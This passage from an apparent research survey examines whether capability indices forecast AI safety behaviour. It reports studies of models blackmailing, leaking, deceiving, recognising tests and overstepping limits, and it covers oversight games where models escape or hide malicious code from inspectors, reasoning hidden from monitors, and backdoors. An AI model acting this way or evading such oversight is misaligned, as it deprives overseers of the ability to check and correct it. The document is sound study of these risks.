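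Sensitivity to goal conflict did seem to grow with capability. The effect was largest in the Claude 4.5 models, and much of it came from one scenario in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. With a goal conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email. The study counted that as misbehavior, though it may have been sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this scenario and three others that were open to interpretation, the effect of goal conflict shrank sharply in the two most capable groups, and the strategic share in those groups fell substantially. The evidence for growing sensitivity is therefore weak, and even the finding of no trend in the strategic share depends somewhat on which scenarios are included.

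Another problem is that a trend across the groups could be a difference between developers. The two most capable groups consist of seven Claude models and five OpenAI models, while only one of the 11 less capable models is a Claude model. Developer differences seem to explain another apparent trend with capability, in the effect of irrelevant text. More irrelevant text increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's.

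Järviniemi and colleagues also took precautions against what they call circular analysis. At first, their models almost never misbehaved, so they had to adjust the scenarios until some did. If a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat to the AI until the AI misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce misbehavior even if the threat was irrelevant, because the researcher tuned everything else to work with it. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of features. They also used randomly chosen models, because tuning a scenario on one model could make that model look worse than the others.

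These precautions make the comparisons fairer, but the researchers still selected unusual scenarios because they produced misbehavior. Some models also produced text stating that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues are more confident in their results for individual models than in the capability trends. They don't consider the trends conclusive because the models differ in training, base rates and awareness of their situation as well as in capability.

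### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If this ability grows with capability, safety tests might overstate safety most for the strongest models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a trend in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity and checked how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved smoothly with model size.

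The curve is less general than the title suggests. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, from the main analysis because they considered their results anomalous. They also used the best probe from any layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances to produce a high score by luck.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) later found no smooth curve in other models. It evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. In the Gemma 2 family, the best probe's AUROC fell with size, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in the larger models.

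*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models directly whether conversations came from a test. A tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17, a comparable or larger gain. Some models mainly recognized the format of benchmark questions. On prompts that separated format from purpose, one Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

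Telling models about their situation changed their behavior. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Models therefore don't simply behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and researchers can't use a capability index to correct safety scores for evaluation awareness.

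All three studies used open models and measured size instead of capability. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the most recent Claude models mentioned being in a test more often than the others did. Such mentions may become more common as capability rises, but Anthropic's training could equally explain the result.

### Oversight and persuasion

Skills follow general capability more dependably than tendencies do, although the relation still depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied how well AI models can supervise stronger ones. Models played four games in which an overseer tries to keep an opponent's misbehavior from succeeding. The researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role in each game and compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena.

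Researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, rise in a straight line as models became more capable, and flatten again once they played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game showed all three stages. This matters for projecting safety trends, because a line fitted to the middle stage will give wrong predictions at both ends.

The slopes differed widely across the four oversight games. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, stronger models were better in both roles, but improved more as villagers. In a debate game, stronger models were better judges but not better debaters. In a simulated escape from an AI company, they were better at monitoring but not at escaping.

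The game of hiding malicious code was the most worrying, because greater capability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors. Stronger attackers did better because they wrote more malicious code that worked, but their working attacks were no more likely to fool the inspector than those of weaker models. A researcher who plotted only the overall success rate might have mistaken better programming for better deception.

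Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of successful oversight when the strongest opponent is 400 rating points above the first overseer. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model helps to check a stronger one. The Elo formula for the overseer's chance of winning a single game is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If both players' skill rose exactly with their general rating and the game favored neither side, an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would have a 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%, chance of winning. The estimated chances were 9.4% for the simulated escape, 10.0% for hidden code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. With the same gap in general capability, the overseer's chance of success can therefore range from about one in ten to about one in two, depending on the game, and it falls further as the opponents get stronger.

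These are games, and pretending to escape from a company is much easier than actually escaping. Engels and colleagues also note that Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect which answers people like rather than how capable a model is.

AISI measured how much conversations with different models changed people's political opinions, and found that models trained with more computing power were more persuasive. For the open models, AISI kept the later stages of training the same, a control that few studies of safety behavior have had. The increase is therefore unlikely to come from differences in how developers fine-tune their models.

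### The results side by side

The correlation strengths in this table are not directly comparable because the studies used different measures and ranges of models. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to behave better.

| Behavior | Study | Capability axis | Sample | Direction as capability rises | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General alignment factor | Petrova and Burden | ECI | 19 models | Better | 0.72 |
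| Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Wang and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA | 21 models | Worse | -0.44 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks, larger set | Wang and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA | 40 models | Unclear | -0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Wang and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA | 41 models | Better | +0.34 (0.03 to 0.60) |
| Resisting attacks | AISI | GPQA | Attacks from a public contest | No clear trend | 9.7% of variance |
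| Avoiding unsafe actions as an agent | *PropensityBench* | Chatbot Arena rating | Three runs per model | Barely better | 0.10 |
| Cheating in hacking exercises | AISI | General capability | At least five models | No clear trend | No coefficient |
| Deception in tool use | Xu and colleagues | One related benchmark | 9 models | Less deception | No coefficient |
| Deception in coding | Xu and colleagues | One related benchmark | 9 models | Slightly more deception | Weak |
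| Deception in long projects | Xu and colleagues | One related benchmark | 9 models | Unclear | Most rates near 100% |
| Strategic share of misbehavior | Järviniemi and colleagues | METR time horizon, ECI as a check | 23 models | No clear trend | Depends on scenarios |
| Sensitivity to goal conflict | Järviniemi and colleagues | METR time horizon | 23 models | More sensitive | Weak, mostly from one scenario |
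| Recognizing tests | Nayan and colleagues | Number of parameters | 37 models | Slightly better at it | +0.07 AUROC per tenfold increase |
| Overseeing other models | Engels and colleagues | Chatbot Arena rating | Four games | Better at it | Slope varies by game |

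## Testing whether the index itself does the predicting

A trend in safety behavior across models can come entirely from differences between their developers. For example, developer B might make stronger models than developer A and also train them more carefully.

| Model | Index | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 140 | 10% |
| A2 | 145 | 12% |
| A3 | 150 | 14% |
| B1 | 155 | 4% |
| B2 | 160 | 6% |
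| B3 | 165 | 8% |

Both developers' models misbehave more as they become more capable, by 0.4 percentage points per index point. But a single line fitted to all six models falls by 0.22 percentage points per index point, and the correlation is -0.54. A researcher who ignored which developer made each model would report that more capable models behave better. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

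### Developer terms

The usual remedy is a regression that gives each developer its own level and all developers the same slope:

misbehavior rate = developer's level + slope × index

For the six models, the slope is 0.4 and the levels are -46 for A and -58 for B. The levels mean little by themselves because no model has an index of 0, but the difference between them means that B's models misbehave 12 percentage points less often than A's at the same index value.

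The regression estimates this slope by comparing each model with its own developer's average. A1 is 5 points below A's average index and 2 percentage points below A's average rate, and A3 is above both averages by the same amounts. B's models follow the same pattern, so the slope is 2 / 5, or 0.4 percentage points per index point. The gap between the two developers' averages no longer affects it.

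Developer terms need a lot of data. Petrova and Burden had ECI scores for 19 models, from a study covering nine developers. If the 19 models include all nine developers, the regression has ten unknowns (nine levels and a slope), and a developer with only one model doesn't help estimate the slope. A multilevel model is a compromise that assumes the developers' levels vary around a common average and pulls each estimate toward that average, most strongly for developers with few models.

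Even if a slope remains after adding developer terms, capability may not be the cause, because a developer's newer models usually have both higher index values and newer safety training. Adding the release date to the regression can separate the effects of capability and safety training only if some models differ in capability but not in date, such as large and small versions released together. The regression also assumes the same slope for every developer, which may be wrong, since Wang and colleagues found positive correlations within some developers and negative correlations within others.

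### Leaving out one developer at a time

A simpler check is to refit the trend several times, leaving out a different developer's models each time. Suppose a third developer, C, has models scoring 145, 150 and 155 on the index that misbehave in 11%, 13% and 15% of trials.

| Models in the fit | Slope (percentage points per index point) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | -0.19 |
| Without A | -0.26 |
| Without C | -0.22 |
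| Without B | +0.35 |

The decline depends entirely on B. Researchers should describe the table as showing a difference between B and the others, not an effect of capability.

The same procedure can test forecasts for a developer that is new to the data. If we fit a line to A's three models and use it to predict B's, we get 16, 18 and 20%. Each forecast is 12 percentage points too high, even though the line has the right slope. Guessing A's average rate of 12% for all three would miss by only 6 points on average. Forecasting a new developer's models therefore requires knowing their overall rate of the behavior as well as how that rate changes with capability.

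Something similar seems to have happened with the trend in the ECI itself. The frontier's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year, later broke the scores down by developer and traced the speedup to OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025. The data for single developers are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. Still, anyone who had used the industry's trend in 2024 to forecast Anthropic's next models would have expected faster progress about a year too early.

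### Error in the index flattens the trend

An index value is an estimate, and errors in it make a fitted trend too shallow. Suppose the true capabilities of a group of models have a standard deviation of 4 points, and their index values contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the fitted slope is then

4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.80

times the true slope. If deception really falls by 1 percentage point per point of capability, the plot shows a fall of about 0.8.

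This happens because the highest index values are partly due to lucky errors. A model that scores 5 points above the group's average is typically only 4 points above it in true capability, and its behavior reflects its true capability. Random errors in the safety score scatter the points up and down, which weakens the correlation and makes the slope less certain, but not systematically shallower.

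An error of 2 points is realistic for some models. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 point. In Epoch's earlier data, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies about 2 points. But these figures include errors that the models share. If Epoch misjudges a benchmark's difficulty, the scores of all the models that took it may move together, and a shift that is the same for every model doesn't change the slope. Only the independent part of the error flattens the trend, and that part is smaller than these figures.

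How much the errors shrink the slope also depends on how widely the models' index scores vary. Across models with a standard deviation of 12 points, an error of 2 points shrinks the slope by less than 3%. Adding developer terms makes the shrinkage worse, because they remove the variation between developers but leave the errors in place. In the six-model example, the index has a standard deviation of 9.4 points overall but only 5 within each developer. With errors of 2 points, a slope across all the models would keep about 96% of its size, and the slope within developers about 86%.

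### Why adjusting for capability leaves some of it behind

Errors in the index also distort comparisons at equal capability. For example, two developers, D and E, might have models that deceive equally often at the same true capability, with deception rising by 1 percentage point per point of capability. If D's models average 150 and E's average 160, E's models deceive 10 percentage points more often, entirely because they are more capable.

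Suppose each developer's models vary around its average with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the index has errors of 2 points as before. The fitted slope is 0.8, so the adjustment removes only 8 of the 10 percentage points. The other 2 appear as a developer effect, so E's models look slightly more deceptive than D's.

Comparing models with equal index values gives the same wrong answer. A D model with an index of 155 is well above D's average, so good luck probably raised its score, and its true capability is about 154 on average. An E model with an index of 155 is below E's average, so bad luck probably lowered its score, and its true capability is about 156 on average. This 2-point difference in true capability produces the 2-percentage-point difference in deception.

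The error can also create a false relation between two safety tests. If both correlate with true capability at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, adjusting for true capability would leave a correlation of zero between them, but adjusting for the noisy index leaves 0.26. This matters little for the link that Wang and colleagues found between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, because capability barely correlated with jailbreak resistance in their original set of models. It matters much more for tests of truthfulness or knowledge.

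A researcher who knows the size of the error can correct for it by dividing the fitted slope by 0.80. To estimate this factor, they can split the benchmarks into two similar halves and calculate an index from each. If the halves correlate at r across the models in the study, the factor for the full index is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.67 gives 0.80. The correlation must come from the models in the study, because it would be much higher across all models since 2023. The halves should also share no graders or agent software, or their errors will be related and the index will look more precise than it is.

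Whether to correct the slope for measurement error depends on how it will be used. The corrected slope describes how behavior changes with true capability. The uncorrected slope is better for forecasting a new model's behavior from its measured index, as long as that index has about as much error as the others. The uncorrected slope is shallower, which already accounts for the chance that a high score is partly luck.

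### Pretraining loss as a competing predictor

Even if a trend holds among models from the same developer, its cause could be something else that rises with the index. Comparing the index with other predictors can test this. One such predictor is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 50% every time, its loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e^loss, which is 2 in this example. Lower values are better for both.

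In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what developers do to a model harnesses intelligence that pretraining has already produced, so progress in AI depends mainly on better text prediction. He proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed alike even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Loss was therefore a better indicator of those models' performance than size.

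Loss has some advantages over a benchmark index for predicting safety behavior. A developer can measure it on one fixed set of text, so it doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks or change when other models get new results. The model being measured also hasn't yet learned to refuse requests and has no task to cheat on, so loss avoids the main ways that safety behavior affects a capability index.

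Loss can't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
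| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and the three Claude models differ by 10 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. He thinks loss tends to indicate the minimum a model can do rather than the maximum.

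The figures don't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models after pretraining, while the AECI measures finished products. Kaplan also chose these models to illustrate his point. Among the four from OpenAI, the correlation between loss and AECI is about +0.08, where we would expect a strong negative one. But four models chosen this way can't show how closely loss and AECI are related in general.

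OpenAI's longer series shows a similar gap. Loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, but the two models are about 27 points apart on the ECI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

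The choice of axis could therefore change how a safety trend looks. On a plot against loss, OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would sit close together, so any change in their behavior would look nearly vertical. The models since early 2026 would be spread out, so the same change would look gradual. OpenAI measured the losses on held-out code from its own codebase. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, so the exact shape of the curve may change with more data.

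Comparisons between developers are harder still. Each developer measures loss on its own data, and models divide text into pieces differently, so a loss of 0.9 from Anthropic would not be equivalent to a loss of 0.9 from OpenAI. Including a separate term for each developer can correct for a constant difference in level, but the slopes may differ too. Outsiders also can't calculate a closed model's loss, whereas anyone with access to the model can run benchmarks.

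The better predictor may depend on the behavior. OpenAI also found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Overseers who read a model's written reasoning can't see this unwritten reasoning, so pretraining loss may be a good predictor of how much they miss. However, it would predict only the ability, not what a model would use it for.

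The index, alone or combined with loss, has a better chance of predicting behavior that a model picks up in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different amounts of reinforcement learning, so a regression on loss alone would forecast the same behavior for both. If the regression included both loss and the index, the index would mostly measure what later training added, and its slope would show whether that addition is associated with worse behavior. Researchers have had little chance to try this because OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves only in November and December 2026.

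According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes tracking a capability score such as the ECI alongside a direct test of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan doesn't use any capability measure as a proxy for safety behavior.

### Alignment effort within one family

Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids most of the differences between developers. The sizes usually share an architecture, training data and a release date, and a researcher can give all of them the same safety training. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

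Canale doesn't measure how often finished models misbehave. He measures how much effort it takes to bring a model's misbehavior below a fixed limit, and models this effort as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size or another measure of its capability, a is a constant, and α differs from one kind of misbehavior to another. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than N, and a developer whose safety budget grows in proportion to N will find the problem easier to handle over time. If α is above 1, the problem will eventually outgrow the budget.

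A plot of misbehavior rates against the index for finished models does not test whether the index itself does the predicting, because those rates also depend on safety effort. Suppose a developer doubles its safety effort with each generation and the misbehavior rate stays at 5%. The plot shows a flat line, although the problem has become twice as hard with each generation. If the developer then stopped increasing its effort, the flat line would be a poor forecast.

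Effort could mean the number of failures a fixed search finds, the amount of safety training a model needs to reach the limit, or the capability it loses during that training. The Qwen study measured effort as the compute used for safety training. Canale also reanalyzed public data on models from Pythia, an older open family, that were trained to classify text despite attempts to fool them. He preregistered both studies, fixing the analysis in advance.

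| Problem | Models | Exponent α | Effort when N grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Qwen2.5 | -0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky dispositions the model states | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 7.8 times |
| Attacks on text classifiers | Pythia | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions are low enough for Canale to conclude that scaling helps. He counts sycophancy as undetermined because its exponent, though below 1, is too uncertain. That exponent falls to 0.83 with two additional training runs of the largest model. For the Pythia classifiers, the 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.78.

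The low exponent for false answers may partly reflect what larger models already know, because a model that starts with fewer false answers needs less training to reach a fixed limit. When Canale instead set the target relative to each model's starting error, larger models had a much weaker advantage on false answers. Truthfulness tests have the same problem, since a model that knows more can appear more honest.

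Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. Knowing the trigger therefore mattered more than the model's size, and a capability index doesn't measure what the trainer knows.

Exponents from small models can also be too optimistic. If a problem has several parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, and Canale proves that the overall exponent can only stay the same or rise with size. For example, let the effort for a small model consist of 90 units that grow with an exponent of 0.5 and 10 units that grow with an exponent of 1.5. The overall exponent starts at

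0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6

For a model 100 times as large, the parts have grown to 900 and 10,000 units, and the overall exponent is 1.4. Projecting from the small model would give about 1,600 units of effort, but the true figure is 10,900. The Qwen results give empirical grounds for this worry, because the exponents for false answers and dispositions rose toward 1 among the larger models.

The results for false answers and dispositions held up on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, though the dispositions result depended on the smallest model. Canale used one training method per problem, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and tested the models with two-choice questions. He makes no claim about frontier assistants. Parameter count is only a rough measure of capability, and results from one model family can't show whether an exponent would be the same for another developer's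 models.

The design uses the same safety training at every size, so differences in the developers' policies can't produce the trend. Its results also show why one exponent for "alignment" would be misleading. Canale cites a preprint on Qwen2.5-VL, a related family that also reads images. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, reliance on shortcuts in the wording of questions fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

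### When the best tendency is in the middle

A straight-line fit can also miss a strong relation when both too much and too little of a tendency cause failure. For example, a model with too little caution helps with harmful requests, while an overcautious model refuses harmless ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends item response theory to cover such cases.

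In the ordinary formula, which the ECI also uses, the chance of success always rises with capability. The new model gives each task a lower and an upper limit, and success is likely only when the tendency lies between them:

success = k × S(slope × (tendency − lower limit)) × S(slope × (upper limit − tendency))

S is the same S-shaped curve as before, and k raises the peak to 100%. The slope is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success at each limit near 50%. As the upper limit moves toward infinity, the last factor and k both approach 1, leaving the ordinary capability formula.

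One example in the paper offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500. The limits for this task are -3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion.

Suppose risk aversion rises steadily with the capability index in five imaginary models. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives these results.

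| Index | Risk aversion | Chance of choosing well |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | -5 | 4% |
| 140 | -3 | 54% |
| 150 | -1 | 100% |
| 160 | 1 | 54% |
| 170 | 3 | 4% |

In this example the index completely determines success, yet both the Pearson and the rank correlation between them are exactly zero. A researcher who tested only the first three models would find that success rises by 4.8 percentage points per index point, and one who tested only the last three would find that it falls just as steeply. Adding a squared term to the regression would reveal the peak here, but only because the example includes models on both sides of it.

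To test the approach, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies, including risk aversion and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that models would seldom answer wrongly for lack of ability. Each question had one option that would attract a model biased in one direction, one for the opposite bias, and one that no strongly biased model should choose. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each question from written guidelines. The researchers then pushed models from six families toward one extreme or the other.

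Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on new tasks, and combining them with capabilities predicted it better than either alone. This is direct evidence that a capability score leaves out something useful for prediction. But models pushed toward an extreme may differ more than ordinary released models do, so the gain could be smaller for released models. The estimates also depend on GPT-4.1 placing the limits correctly.

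### Forecasting the next release

The most convincing test of an index is to forecast the safety behavior of models that were left out of the fit. The forecast also needs to be compared with a simple baseline that doesn't use the index, such as assuming that a developer's next model will behave like its previous one.

The test goes through a developer's past releases in order. At each release, the researcher fits the trend using only earlier models, predicts the new model's misbehavior rate from its index value, and records the error. They also record the error of the simple forecast, which repeats the previous model's rate, and then compare the two average errors. If the index's average error isn't lower, the index adds nothing to a forecast for that developer, however strongly it correlates with misbehavior.

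Suppose that after the six models at the start of this section, developer A releases a model with an index of 155 that misbehaves in 15% of trials, and developer B releases one with an index of 170 that misbehaves in 11%.

| Forecast | A's new model (actual rate 15%) | B's new model (actual rate 11%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for all models | 8.5% | 5.2% | 6.2 points |
| Repeat the developer's previous result | 14% | 8% | 2.0 points |
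| Line with developer terms | 16% | 10% | 1.0 point |

The single line's error is three times that of a forecast that repeats the previous result. With developer terms added, the index has half the error of that simple forecast. In this example, the index is therefore useful only to someone who also knows the developer's record.

Two forecasts are weak evidence. If the index and the simple forecast were equally good, the index would still do better in at least eight of ten comparisons about 5% of the time by chance.

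*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to compare six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents, checking forecasts for past models against their known results. Some methods predicted agent performance directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general capability score, such as a principal component or an Elo rating, and used that to predict agent performance. The same comparison with a misbehavior rate as the target would show whether the index predicts it better than release date does.

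*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* is a precedent for using a single new release's index value to forecast another of its results. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which also measures capability, so an index is much more likely to predict it than to predict a deception rate.

A fair test has to use the index values available when the forecast was made, because later refits contain information the forecaster could not have had. The safety test, its grader and its settings must stay the same across releases, or the forecast errors will partly reflect changes in the test. If possible, the researcher should publish each forecast before anyone runs the safety test on the new model. Forecasts for past models are weaker evidence, because a researcher who knows the results can keep trying different curves until one fits.

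The researcher should also forecast a range. If 90% intervals contain the actual rate in only half of the releases, the method is overconfident even if its average error is small. When rates are close to zero, errors in percentage points can hide important differences, since 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold but are less than a point apart. The researcher can avoid this by comparing forecasts on the log-odds scale, or by how probable the observed number of incidents was under each forecast.

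Predicting that a new model will repeat the previous model's result can also fail badly. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol, this method would have forecast a 48% overstepping rate for GPT-6 Astra, but the actual rate was zero. A four-point rise in the index gave no reason to expect such a drop either. Knowing that OpenAI had worked on the problem would have helped, so a forecaster should also test a version of the forecasting model that includes what the developer has disclosed about its safety training.
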